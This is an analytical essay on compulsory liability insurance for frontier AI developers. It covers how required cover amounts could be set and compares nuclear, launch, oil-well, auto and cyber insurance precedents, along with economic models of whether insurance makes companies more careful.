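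The worst loss from some AI systems can be estimated. A company whose AI controls chlorine in swimming pools can count the pools and the swimmers, find out how much chlorine each tank holds, and estimate how many people a dangerous dose would injure. It also has to allow for a faulty update that reaches every pool at once. The estimate would be rough, but probably good enough to show whether the company needs €2 million or €200 million of cover.

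A general-purpose model has no fixed list of pools, and its developer may not know about every dangerous use. Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate because a criminal, unlike falling debris, will look for another route after learning that one is blocked. Experts can describe and rank scenarios, and tests can show whether a model could help with one, but neither can reliably establish that a loss has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening.

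A less demanding cut-off would help. Experts might be able to agree on whether a loss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year, and a regulator could require cover up to that level while admitting that it ignores rarer losses. The estimate would still vary several-fold, as the table of percentiles shows, but it would not depend on probabilities that nobody can check.

### Who would make the estimate

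A developer knows the most about its model and customers, but a low estimate saves it money. Spain still lets operators do the analysis, and its environment ministry, MITECO, has published criteria that authorities can use to check it. Checking is easier when many sites are similar, because an official who has seen 50 chemical stores will notice an implausible figure for the next one. Officials checking a frontier AI developer's estimate would have few similar cases to compare, because only a few companies train frontier models and each model is new.

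The regulator could make the estimate itself from the developer's data, as the FAA does. The FAA has 90 days to decide once it has the information it needs, and can revise the amount later if the facts change. An AI regulator would need staff who understand the models, the possible attacks and insurance, and would have to keep up with new releases. It could use the reports of the outside auditors that the FRONTIER Act would require, but it couldn't work out how much an accident would cost from an auditor's finding that a company follows its safety plan.

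Companies also need to be able to challenge the result. The advisory committee complained that launch companies couldn't see how the FAA reached its amounts, and that the agency had refused to give the committee full access to its contractor's reports. The committee asked for a breakdown of what contributed most to each amount, so that companies could lower it by changing a launch site or flight path. With a similar breakdown, an AI developer could lower its amount by removing a dangerous capability or refusing a risky type of customer. Some details would have to stay secret, because a precise description of how a model could help with a biological attack would also help an attacker. Reviewers with security clearance could examine those details.

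An estimate that is too low is less likely to be challenged than one that is too high, because the developer benefits from it and the people it might hurt don't yet know they will be victims. GAO challenged the estimates for launches because taxpayers may have to pay for losses above the required cover. A law on AI could give the same task to a state attorney general or a public advocate, with access to the model's test results and the right to appeal.

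The estimate affects the required amount only if it is below the law's ceiling. An offshore operator that carries the full $150 million doesn't have to calculate its worst spill. If an AI law had the launch rules' $500 million ceiling, a frontier developer would need $500 million of cover whether its worst probable loss was $2.2 billion or $10 billion. It would need less if insurers were not willing to sell that much at a reasonable cost.

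## Amounts set by what insurers can supply

The estimated worst loss can be more than any insurer will cover. A legislature can avoid requiring cover that companies can't buy by asking insurers how much they are willing to sell. The law then requires that amount and assigns losses above it to someone else, such as the rest of the industry or the government.

The practical case for this method is that a company can't hold a policy nobody sells, so requiring one amounts to a ban. CSIS recounts that the United States and its European allies used this effect against Iran in 2012 by cutting off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Most ports would not let the tankers dock without it, and Iran's oil exports collapsed. A legislature that required more AI cover than insurers offer could unintentionally stop AI developers from operating.

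Setting the amount by what insurers can supply also avoids having to estimate the size of a 1 in 10 million disaster. But the resulting figure reflects how much insurers are willing to risk, not how much harm a company could do, so how well it protects victims depends on who pays for losses above it.

### Private insurance, then every reactor owner, then Congress

The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at US nuclear power plants. It requires private insurance for each plant, and for large reactors the amount must be "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources", according to the Federal Register's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023). That amount is now $500 million per site, all of it sold by a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers.

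If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

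| Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|
| The insurers' pool | $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion, or $15.8 billion with the surcharge |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | no set amount |

The owners pay only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years, so victims of a very large accident might wait years for part of their compensation.

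The industry owes nothing above these amounts, a limit that critics call a subsidy. If damages exceed them, Congress must decide whether more relief is needed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Congress has to consider paying but hasn't promised to pay, so this is weaker than a backstop, although CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind the other two layers.

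No accident has yet used up the private insurance available. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available.

### How the private layer has grown

Raising the insured amount is quick. On 14 July 2023, American Nuclear Insurers told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by letter that it would raise its maximum from $450 million to $500 million. The Act required the NRC to match the increase, so it changed its rule without consulting the public, and the new amount applied from 1 January 2024. No one had to gather evidence on the cost of accidents or win a vote in Congress, as supporters of a higher trucking minimum have tried to do for years.

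Earlier increases followed the same pattern. The Federal Register (2010) records a rise from $300 million to $375 million, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2016) records the next rise, to $450 million. The table adjusts the amounts for US consumer price inflation.

| Year | Private insurance | Amount with the same purchasing power in 2025 |
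|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $690 million |
| 1979 | $140 million | $620 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $530 million |
| 1989 | $200 million | $520 million |
| 2010 | $375 million | $550 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | $590 million |
| 2024 | $500 million | $510 million |

The private layer is more than eight times as large as in 1957, but it is worth less after inflation. Since 1982 it has only roughly kept up with prices, even though insurers have had decades to study an industry with few claims.

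The early increases in insurance also gave victims no more money. In 1957 the total available was $560 million, made up of $60 million of insurance and up to $500 million from the government. From 1965, each increase in the insurance reduced the government's share by the same amount. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), that share eventually disappeared after Congress made reactor owners liable in 1975 for up to $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the owners' combined liability reached $400 million, which with $160 million of insurance made $560 million. Victims could still recover no more than in 1957, although prices had more than tripled.

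From then on, each newly licensed reactor added $5 million to the total. Congress made the large increases, raising the owners' maximum payment per reactor to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, with adjustments for inflation. The $16.3 billion available today is about two and a half times the original $560 million in real terms, and almost all of it comes from owners' payments, whose maximum Congress set. Price-Anderson is therefore weaker evidence for relying on insurers than it first appears.

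### What AI companies can buy

AI companies can buy much less cover. Armilla, a specialist backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million per company, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Large developers can get more by combining cover from several insurers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the insurance broker Aon.

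Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle copyright claims. A mandate aimed at physical disasters might not cover such claims, but the settlement shows that a developer can already owe far more than the largest known AI policy would pay.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reportedly considered "captives", insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive adds protection if it buys reinsurance from outside insurers. Otherwise it holds only the developer's own money. If a law counted a captive's policy toward the required cover, a developer could report $2 billion of insurance with no outside insurer bearing any of the risk.

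The specialist limits may also understate how much insurers would pay today. Many ordinary business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover harm it causes. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. On that estimate, a regulator that counted only specialist policies would miss most of the existing cover.

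That cover is becoming less dependable. More than 60 groups of insurers applied to US states in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and CSIS cites a report that state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers that get permission may not use it, and AIG, for one, has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Other insurers are expanding their cover, including CFC, which added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026.

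A mandate would probably increase supply, but at a high price. Trout spoke to insurers and concluded that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. By comparison, $500 million of cover for a nuclear site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the limit. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would offer much more than $500 million to one developer.

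A law that copied the nuclear wording would have to define "reasonable cost". At a premium of 10 percent, a developer could argue that the available insurance was not reasonably priced and that its required amount should therefore be lower. The nuclear regulator rarely has to settle such arguments because only one pool sells the insurance and the premium is small compared with the cost of running a reactor.

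### Why insurers keep the limits low

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the risk: whether losses are random, how large the biggest could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as its customer does. Two more are whether insurers can charge enough and customers will accept the limits on offer. The last two are whether the insurance is legal and consistent with public policy.

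In October 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, applied this test to generative AI. CSIS reports that AI failed three criteria, raised significant problems on five and passed one, but it gives two different lists of the three failures. Both lists include the largest possible loss and the gap in information, but one adds the average loss and the other adds the frequency of losses.

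An insurer often doesn't know which AI models a customer uses, what for, or whether anyone checks their output. It can inspect a warehouse's sprinklers, but it has no comparable standard for checking an AI system. If it can't tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge both for the average risk. The careful ones may then decide not to buy, which leaves the insurer with the riskiest customers. A low limit on cover reduces what the insurer can lose on a customer it has misjudged.

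CSIS illustrates how much AI losses vary by comparing an Air Canada chatbot case that cost 812 Canadian dollars with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since an insurer could price wrong answers about fares separately from copyright disputes over training data. But each type still has too few cases to calculate a reliable average.

The largest possible loss is harder to deal with, because one faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the full amount in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten a year, totalling $100 million. More than 20 would be very unlikely, so $200 million would pay the claims in more than 99 years out of 100.

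Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that it fails for all of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but a failure would produce $10 billion in claims at once. With $200 million, the insurer could safely cover only 20 businesses, or offer all 1,000 $200,000 each. Better data on how often models fail would help the insurer set the premium, but would not reduce the claims from a failure.

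Insurers can limit their exposure to reactor accidents more easily than their exposure to AI accidents. Price-Anderson directs claims to the plant's operator, even if a designer or supplier was at fault, and other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. An insurer in the pool therefore knows the most it can lose on a site. With AI, the same insurer might have to pay claims against the developer, claims against a hospital that used the model, and the hospital's own losses. Trout suggests that making the developer alone liable for certain catastrophes could let insurers offer it more cover.

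Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two US scholars of insurance law, think the worry about supply is overdone. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That seems likely for ordinary losses. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and its growth is weak evidence that insurers will ever offer tens of billions of dollars in cover for the failure of a single model.

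### From $500 million to $20 billion

Weil would require insurance only for the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a 2024 report he co-wrote, had already recommended compulsory cover for certain uses of AI.

The size of this layer depends partly on where it starts. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after a developer has used up its own assets. For a developer with $10 billion, a $500 million policy of this kind would cover losses between $10 billion and $10.5 billion. Victims could collect up to $10.5 billion whether the policy paid first or last, but an insurer that paid last would hardly ever have to pay, so the premium should be lower and insurers might offer more cover. For a start-up with $5 million, the policy would have to pay for almost any serious accident.

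The largest single liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions. Trout judges that even companies with several policies never hold more than about $20 billion of cover in total. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly $1.1 trillion of capital that US property and liability insurers together have to absorb unexpected losses. The limit reflects how much insurers will risk on one customer rather than how much money they have.

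No insurer has offered an AI developer anything close to that. The $20 billion is what the market might supply for a risk it understood well, while $500 million is nearer to what it might supply now. A law that required "the insurable amount" without defining it could mean either figure, even though the first is 40 times the second.

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover, for specified catastrophes only. That is several times what Trout expects insurers to offer, so the plan includes ways to create more supply. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear companies did to insure their plants. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint association. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing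 Risk* (2026).

With a mutual, required cover can exceed what insurers already sell. If five developers each contributed $400 million, they would have $2 billion without any outside insurer. But most of that money would still be the developers' own, and one disaster could use it all. The mutual would then need new contributions before it could cover another.

In July 2026, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and catastrophe models. For the most extreme risks, it suggests a mutual insurer, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. CSIS reports that the paper also sketches a version of the nuclear layers, with about $500 million paid privately and an industry-funded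 pool in the low tens of billions. The federal government would stand behind both.

These figures come from people who know the market well, but they are not independent of one another. Trout and Weil both helped write the July report, which has 37 authors. Trout works for AIUC, which produced the report and sells AI insurance, but finished the research for the earlier article before joining and received no money from the company for it. Other authors of the report came from the insurers QBE and Generali, and from Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A mandate would bring the insurers new customers, and a shared layer would mean that a developer did not bear its largest losses alone. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends such auditors.

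### A $30 billion loss

If a developer released a faulty update that shut down 10,000 hospitals and businesses, and a court found the developer liable for $3 million to each, it would owe $30 billion. A $300 million policy like the one OpenAI reportedly has would pay 1 percent of that.

Under the July 2026 sketch, the first $500 million would come from private sources, and the industry pool would pay next. CSIS calls the first $500 million a "private retention", which leaves open whether the developer or its insurer would pay it. "Low tens of billions" could mean several amounts, and which one is chosen makes a large difference.

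| Size of the industry pool | Private money | Paid by the pool | Left for the government or the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $19.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $29.5 billion | nothing |

Even the largest of these pools would be too small for some scenarios. Rosanes reports that a severe AI event in the July report causes about $100 billion in direct losses, which would leave $69.5 billion unpaid.

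The pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. If five developers shared $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times what an owner owes per reactor. Dividing the bill by revenue would lower the smaller developers' shares, but the largest would owe even more. If the pool collected its money only after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme does, victims would depend on every developer still being able to pay. Customers might stop using AI after the disaster and investors might withdraw, so developers could lose much of their income just as the bill arrived. Reactor owners face a similar risk. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

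The table assumes that the 10,000 shutdowns count as one event. If a court treated them as separate events, each would cost $3 million, below the $500 million at which the pool starts to pay. The developer's insurer would then pay up to its yearly limit, and the pool would pay nothing. This question rarely comes up with a reactor accident, which happens at a known site on a known date.

CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of failure qualifies, how large the combined losses must be and which official decides. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The two sides argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and didn't settle until January 2024.

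### Insurers' caution and the public's protection

If required cover depends on supply, insurers decide how much protection the public gets, although protecting the public isn't their job. Insurers offer less cover when they are unsure of a risk, so the required amount may be lowest for the newest and least understood systems. Developers have little reason to object, since a lower amount saves them money, and the people who might be harmed have no part in setting it.

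The supply of cover can also fall just when people most want it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and many then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses. If a major AI failure had the same effect, companies required by law to carry "the maximum available" would have to carry less cover after the failure than before it.

Supporters can reply that the amount is only a starting point, which regulators can review as capacity grows. The nuclear rule shows that such reviews can be fast and uncontroversial but may achieve little, because the private layer is still worth less than in 1957. If the law ties the amount to supply, it rises only when insurers choose to offer more, however often regulators review it.

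A better reply is that the private layer was meant to pay quickly for accidents that insurers can handle, not to match the worst loss. It did this at Three Mile Island, where adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. On this view, the layers above it protect against disasters, and legislators can choose their size.

Whether the method provides enough cover therefore depends on the upper layers. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that $47.8 billion would be available for a similar US accident involving three reactors at one site. An AI law that required $500 million of insurance and left the upper layers for later would adopt only the smallest part of the nuclear model.

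Legislators can also set a minimum that applies even when insurers offer less, since companies can prove they can pay in ways other than insurance. Suppose a law requires the maximum available insurance, but never less than $300 million, adjusted for inflation. While insurers offer $500 million, a developer has to buy that much. If insurers cut their limit to $50 million after a disaster, the developer has to show that it can pay the other $250 million itself. A large developer could easily do so. A start-up might have to stop operating, but only because legislators had decided that the public should accept no less than $300 million.

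## Whether more required cover makes companies more careful

Legislators who set a high minimum usually hope the cover will prevent accidents as well as pay for them. They rely on premiums to give companies a reason to take care, even those with too little money to pay the damages they might owe.

The standard model of this incentive comes from the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he showed how a lack of assets weakens the reason to take care. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he compared two remedies, requiring companies to insure and requiring them to own enough to pay for the harm themselves.

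### What a company saves by being careful

In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x)E

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and E is what the accident would cost the company, either directly or through premiums that depend on how careful it is. The best level of spending for society minimises the same sum with the full harm in place of E. When E is smaller than the harm, the company spends too little.

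Suppose an AI company with $1 billion in assets could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm. It could cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by spending $20 million a year on precautions. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 million a year (0.5 percent of $10 billion), so the precautions are worth the money. But the company can lose only its $1 billion. Its own expected loss would fall by $5 million a year, so it doesn't spend the $20 million.

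If a law requires $4 billion of cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $40 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The precaution then saves the company $20 million on the premium and reduces its own expected loss by $5 million. The $25 million total is more than the precaution costs, so the company takes the precaution.

Less cover would also have worked. A precaution that costs $20 million and cuts the chance by half a percentage point pays for itself once $4 billion is at stake, and the company's assets already supply $1 billion of that. The break-even point is therefore $3 billion of cover, less than a third of the worst loss. In general:

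break-even cover = (cost of the precaution / fall in the chance of an accident) − the company's assets

The table applies the formula to precautions that all cut the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Amount that must be at stake | Break-even cover |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 billion | none |
| $20 million | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| $40 million | $8 billion | $7 billion |
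| $50 million | $10 billion | $9 billion |

The most useful minimum thus depends on what precautions cost, and a legislature may know even less about that than about the size of the worst loss. A $3 billion requirement is enough to make a company take the $20 million precaution but not the $40 million one, although society would gain from both.

The example assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens. Taking the precaution therefore eliminates the company's 1 percent chance of having to pay, instead of halving it, so spending the $20 million is worthwhile with only $2 billion at stake. Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence for this reason. But a court has to decide which precautions the company should have taken, and that may be hard for a new AI system.

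Some precautions make an accident smaller rather than less likely. An AI company might release a model to a few customers first, or build a way to shut it down quickly. Suppose a precaution like this limits the harm to $6 billion instead of $10 billion. With $4 billion of cover and $1 billion of assets, the insurer and the company would lose the full $5 billion either way, so neither gains from the precaution. If the precaution costs $20 million a year and the chance of an accident stays at 1 percent, cover and assets together have to reach $8 billion before the company will pay for it. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for precautions of this kind. They found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity altogether could even be best.

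Required cover also affects whether a company runs a dangerous system. Without insurance, the careless company in the example expects to lose $10 million a year to accidents. With $4 billion of cover, it pays about $50 million, including the premium. If the system earns $30 million a year, the company will withdraw it, which is a good result because the expected harm is $100 million. Shavell warns that a requirement can also stop useful activities if their operators can't afford the premium. That is less of a worry for companies that can borrow against their expected profits.

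Shavell's case for requiring cover is also weaker when the victims are the company's own customers. Customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product, so the company already has a reason to make it safer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can at least ask how it performs, whereas people who fall ill in an epidemic that a model helped to start had no chance to do so.

### When the insurer can't see the precautions

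The insurer in the example knows whether the company has spent the $20 million. If it couldn't tell, it would have to charge $40 million either way, and the company's gain from the precaution would fall back to about $5 million. The gain would be slightly lower, at $4.8 million, because the company would have spent part of its assets on the premium and have less left to lose. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a utility with a nuclear plant. If insurers can't tell how well the utility trains the plant's operators, insurance gives it less reason to train them.

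Most real insurers know something, but not everything, about how careful their customers are. The table shows how much the company gains each year from the $20 million precaution, leaving out the premium's small effect on its assets.

| Required cover | Premium reflects the full fall in risk | Premium reflects half of it | Premium reflects none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
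| $3 billion | $20 million | $12.5 million | $5 million |
| $6 billion | $35 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| $9 billion | $50 million | $27.5 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $25 million | nothing |

When the premium reflects only half of the fall in risk, the break-even point doubles from $3 billion to $6 billion. A legislature can therefore make up for an insurer's partial knowledge by requiring more cover. If the premium doesn't respond to care at all, no amount of cover helps. In that case, $10 billion of cover pays for the whole accident, so the company keeps its own $1 billion and has no financial reason left to be careful. A retention would restore some of that incentive.

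A higher minimum can make a rich company less careful. Suppose the company has $12 billion instead of $1 billion. Without insurance, it would have to pay the full $10 billion itself, so the precaution saves it $50 million a year and it spends the $20 million. If the law makes it buy $8 billion of insurance at a flat premium, it has only $2 billion of its own at stake. The precaution then saves it only $10 million a year, so it stops taking the precaution and the accident becomes twice as likely.

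Laws can avoid this by accepting proof of assets in place of insurance. In Shavell's model, a company with enough assets to meet the requirement never buys cover, so it still has the same reason to take care. Shavell also finds that when insurers can't observe care, a pure asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance. A company that has to own $4 billion could lose that money if it causes harm, which gives it a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects it. But companies that can't raise the money have to stay out of the market, including some whose products are worth the risk.

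### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The best evidence that a requirement can improve care comes from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its owner should plug it so that it doesn't leak into groundwater. Small operators in Texas could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state. A 2001 law required them to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based the price on a company's ability to pay and its safety history, according to the American Economic Association, so careful companies could expect to pay less.

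Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each operator had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, and operators couldn't change them. Similar operators therefore came under the rule at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety, so Boomhower could compare the output of operators with and without bonds in the same month.

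Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that about 28 percent of the smallest fifth of operators closed in the year the rule took effect, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7 percent.

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Wells left unplugged by departing companies, per lease | down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | down 25% |
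| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | down 69% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | down 5% |

The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. The result for blowouts is less certain. Boomhower used Louisiana, which had no such rule change, to check whether something else had made drilling safer across the region. That comparison reduces the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 97 percent. The rule change probably did reduce blowouts, but the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than 51 percent.

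These improvements came partly from a change in who did the drilling. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so the figures don't show how much more careful any one company became. If a mandate drove out small AI developers, the largest ones would likewise take over their customers, but they may not be the safest.

The Texas requirement was also small. Operators with up to ten wells had to post a $25,000 bond, while NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost of plugging a single well at $20,000 to $180,000. This supports the idea that a minimum can work even when it is far below the worst loss. But Boomhower compared conditions before and after only one requirement, so the study can't show whether a bond ten times as large would have prevented more accidents.

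Companies may also look for ways around a requirement. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that owners often sell low-revenue wells to companies with lower revenue. The wells then produce about as much as before but are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could likewise license a risky model to a partner with few assets. To prevent this, a law could require the original developer to keep its cover for as long as anyone runs the model.

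### Compulsory insurance and road deaths

Car insurance provides evidence in the other direction. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied how deaths changed when a new insurance law led more drivers to buy cover. They used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, a period when many states made insurance compulsory. Simply comparing states with many and few insured drivers would have been misleading, because the states also differ in their roads and drinking habits.

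Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2 percent for each percentage point fall in the share of drivers without insurance. They also found that no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for the accidents they cause, raised deaths by about 6 percent. Both results suggest that people drive less carefully when someone else will pay for the harm they cause.

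This is what Shavell's model predicts when insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. A car insurer knows a driver's age and past claims, but not whether the driver is looking at a phone. The estimate depends on the assumption that the new laws affected deaths only through insurance, but a state that made insurance compulsory might have changed other traffic rules in the same year. The study also measures whether drivers had insurance, not how much they had, so like the Texas study it provides little evidence about the effect of raising a minimum.

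Car insurers have also made roads safer in ways that a comparison between states would not show. Weil points out that they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. A manufacturer that improves a car to get a better rating sells the safer car in every state. Such research saves insurers money on claims even if they can't monitor how their customers drive.

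AI developers are more like oil companies than drivers in that an insurer can visit them and ask for records. But checking whether a well has a plug is much easier than checking whether a model will behave safely in a situation nobody has tested.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, since it also covers complicated software and a danger that changes every year. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market. The department hoped that insurers would work out which defences stop attacks and offer discounts to companies that used them.

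Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies more careful. The market grew, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry instead of its security. They relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised and raised premiums sharply.

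Insurers sometimes had reasons not to learn more. A detailed report on a breach could help them price the next policy, but victims might obtain it and use it in a lawsuit against the policyholder. Technical inspections also cost money, and an insurer trying to win customers in a growing market may prefer to skip them. CSIS concludes that the cyber market matured without developing a way to verify that companies have the controls they claim.

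*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, a Tech Policy Press article, gives a more favourable account of the same history. It credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes insist on such measures, so the two accounts mainly disagree about how much good this did. Neither compares breaches at insured companies with breaches at similar uninsured ones. There is fairly strong evidence that premiums rarely reflected a company's security, but weaker evidence that insurance left security unchanged.

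If AI insurers also price by revenue, a higher minimum will give victims more money to claim from without making companies more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this and would rather have the government require tests, audits and reports of AI harms.

Insurers of frontier developers may do better than cyber insurers, because larger premiums can pay for closer inspections. A cyber insurer that earns $20,000 a year from a customer can't spend $200,000 on examining its network. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, a $2 million inspection would cost only about a tenth of a frontier developer's yearly premium for $300 million of cover. Weil says an insurer can also charge extra when it can't evaluate a system, which gives the developer a reason to open it to testers. Requiring more cover could therefore help insurers learn more about the systems they insure, because a larger possible loss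 justifies a more thorough inspection.

Money alone isn't enough, though, because an inspector can only reward good practice if experts know what it is, and Schwarcz and Wolff see no clear agreement on how to secure AI systems. Their point about competition also applies here, since an insurer may win a developer's business by asking fewer questions than its rivals.

### Can a company worth $1.75 trillion be judgment-proof?

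How much this matters for AI depends partly on how many developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award. Weil writes that the largest harms AI systems might cause far exceed what AI companies could be sold for, and that judgments above that value "deter nothing". Required insurance would make more money available to pay those judgments.

Trout had once made a similar argument, but dropped it after looking at the companies' finances and finding that the largest could absorb a $20 billion liability. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. They probably didn't have the cash, but might have been able to raise it if the disaster didn't frighten their investors.

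Those figures are out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, so a $20 billion liability would have equalled a third of its value. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The same liability would now be about 1 percent of its value. Investors paid about $81 billion for shares in the offering alone.

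A company's market value reflects the profits investors hope for, not the cash it holds, and a major accident could destroy those hopes just when the company needs to raise money. According to Thomas Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week even without an accident. But the company would still be worth $175 billion after a 90 percent fall, so it is hard to see how $20 billion could bankrupt it.

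Trout's conclusion about losses of that size is therefore stronger now than when it was published. Weil's argument still holds for larger losses. An essay in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills one million people. At the $3 million per casualty that US regulators use for rocket launches, compensation would be $3 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

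Required cover can do very little about such a loss. Adding $20 billion of insurance to a company worth $1.75 trillion raises the amount at stake by about 1 percent. For a smaller company such as the French developer Mistral, which Trout valued at about $6 billion, $2 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake by a third. If a higher minimum makes companies more careful by fixing the judgment-proof problem, it will do so mostly at smaller developers.

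### Racing and overconfidence

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main reason developers take too little care. Trout's instinct is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, because they care more about winning the race to build more powerful AI.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety. A developer whose model makes fewer false statements will win customers, so it has a reason to work on that problem whatever the law requires. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and time spent on it may let a rival get ahead. Trout argues that developers neglect such work, citing reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.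 The survey shows that many informed people were worried, but it doesn't show how much competition contributes to the neglect of safety.

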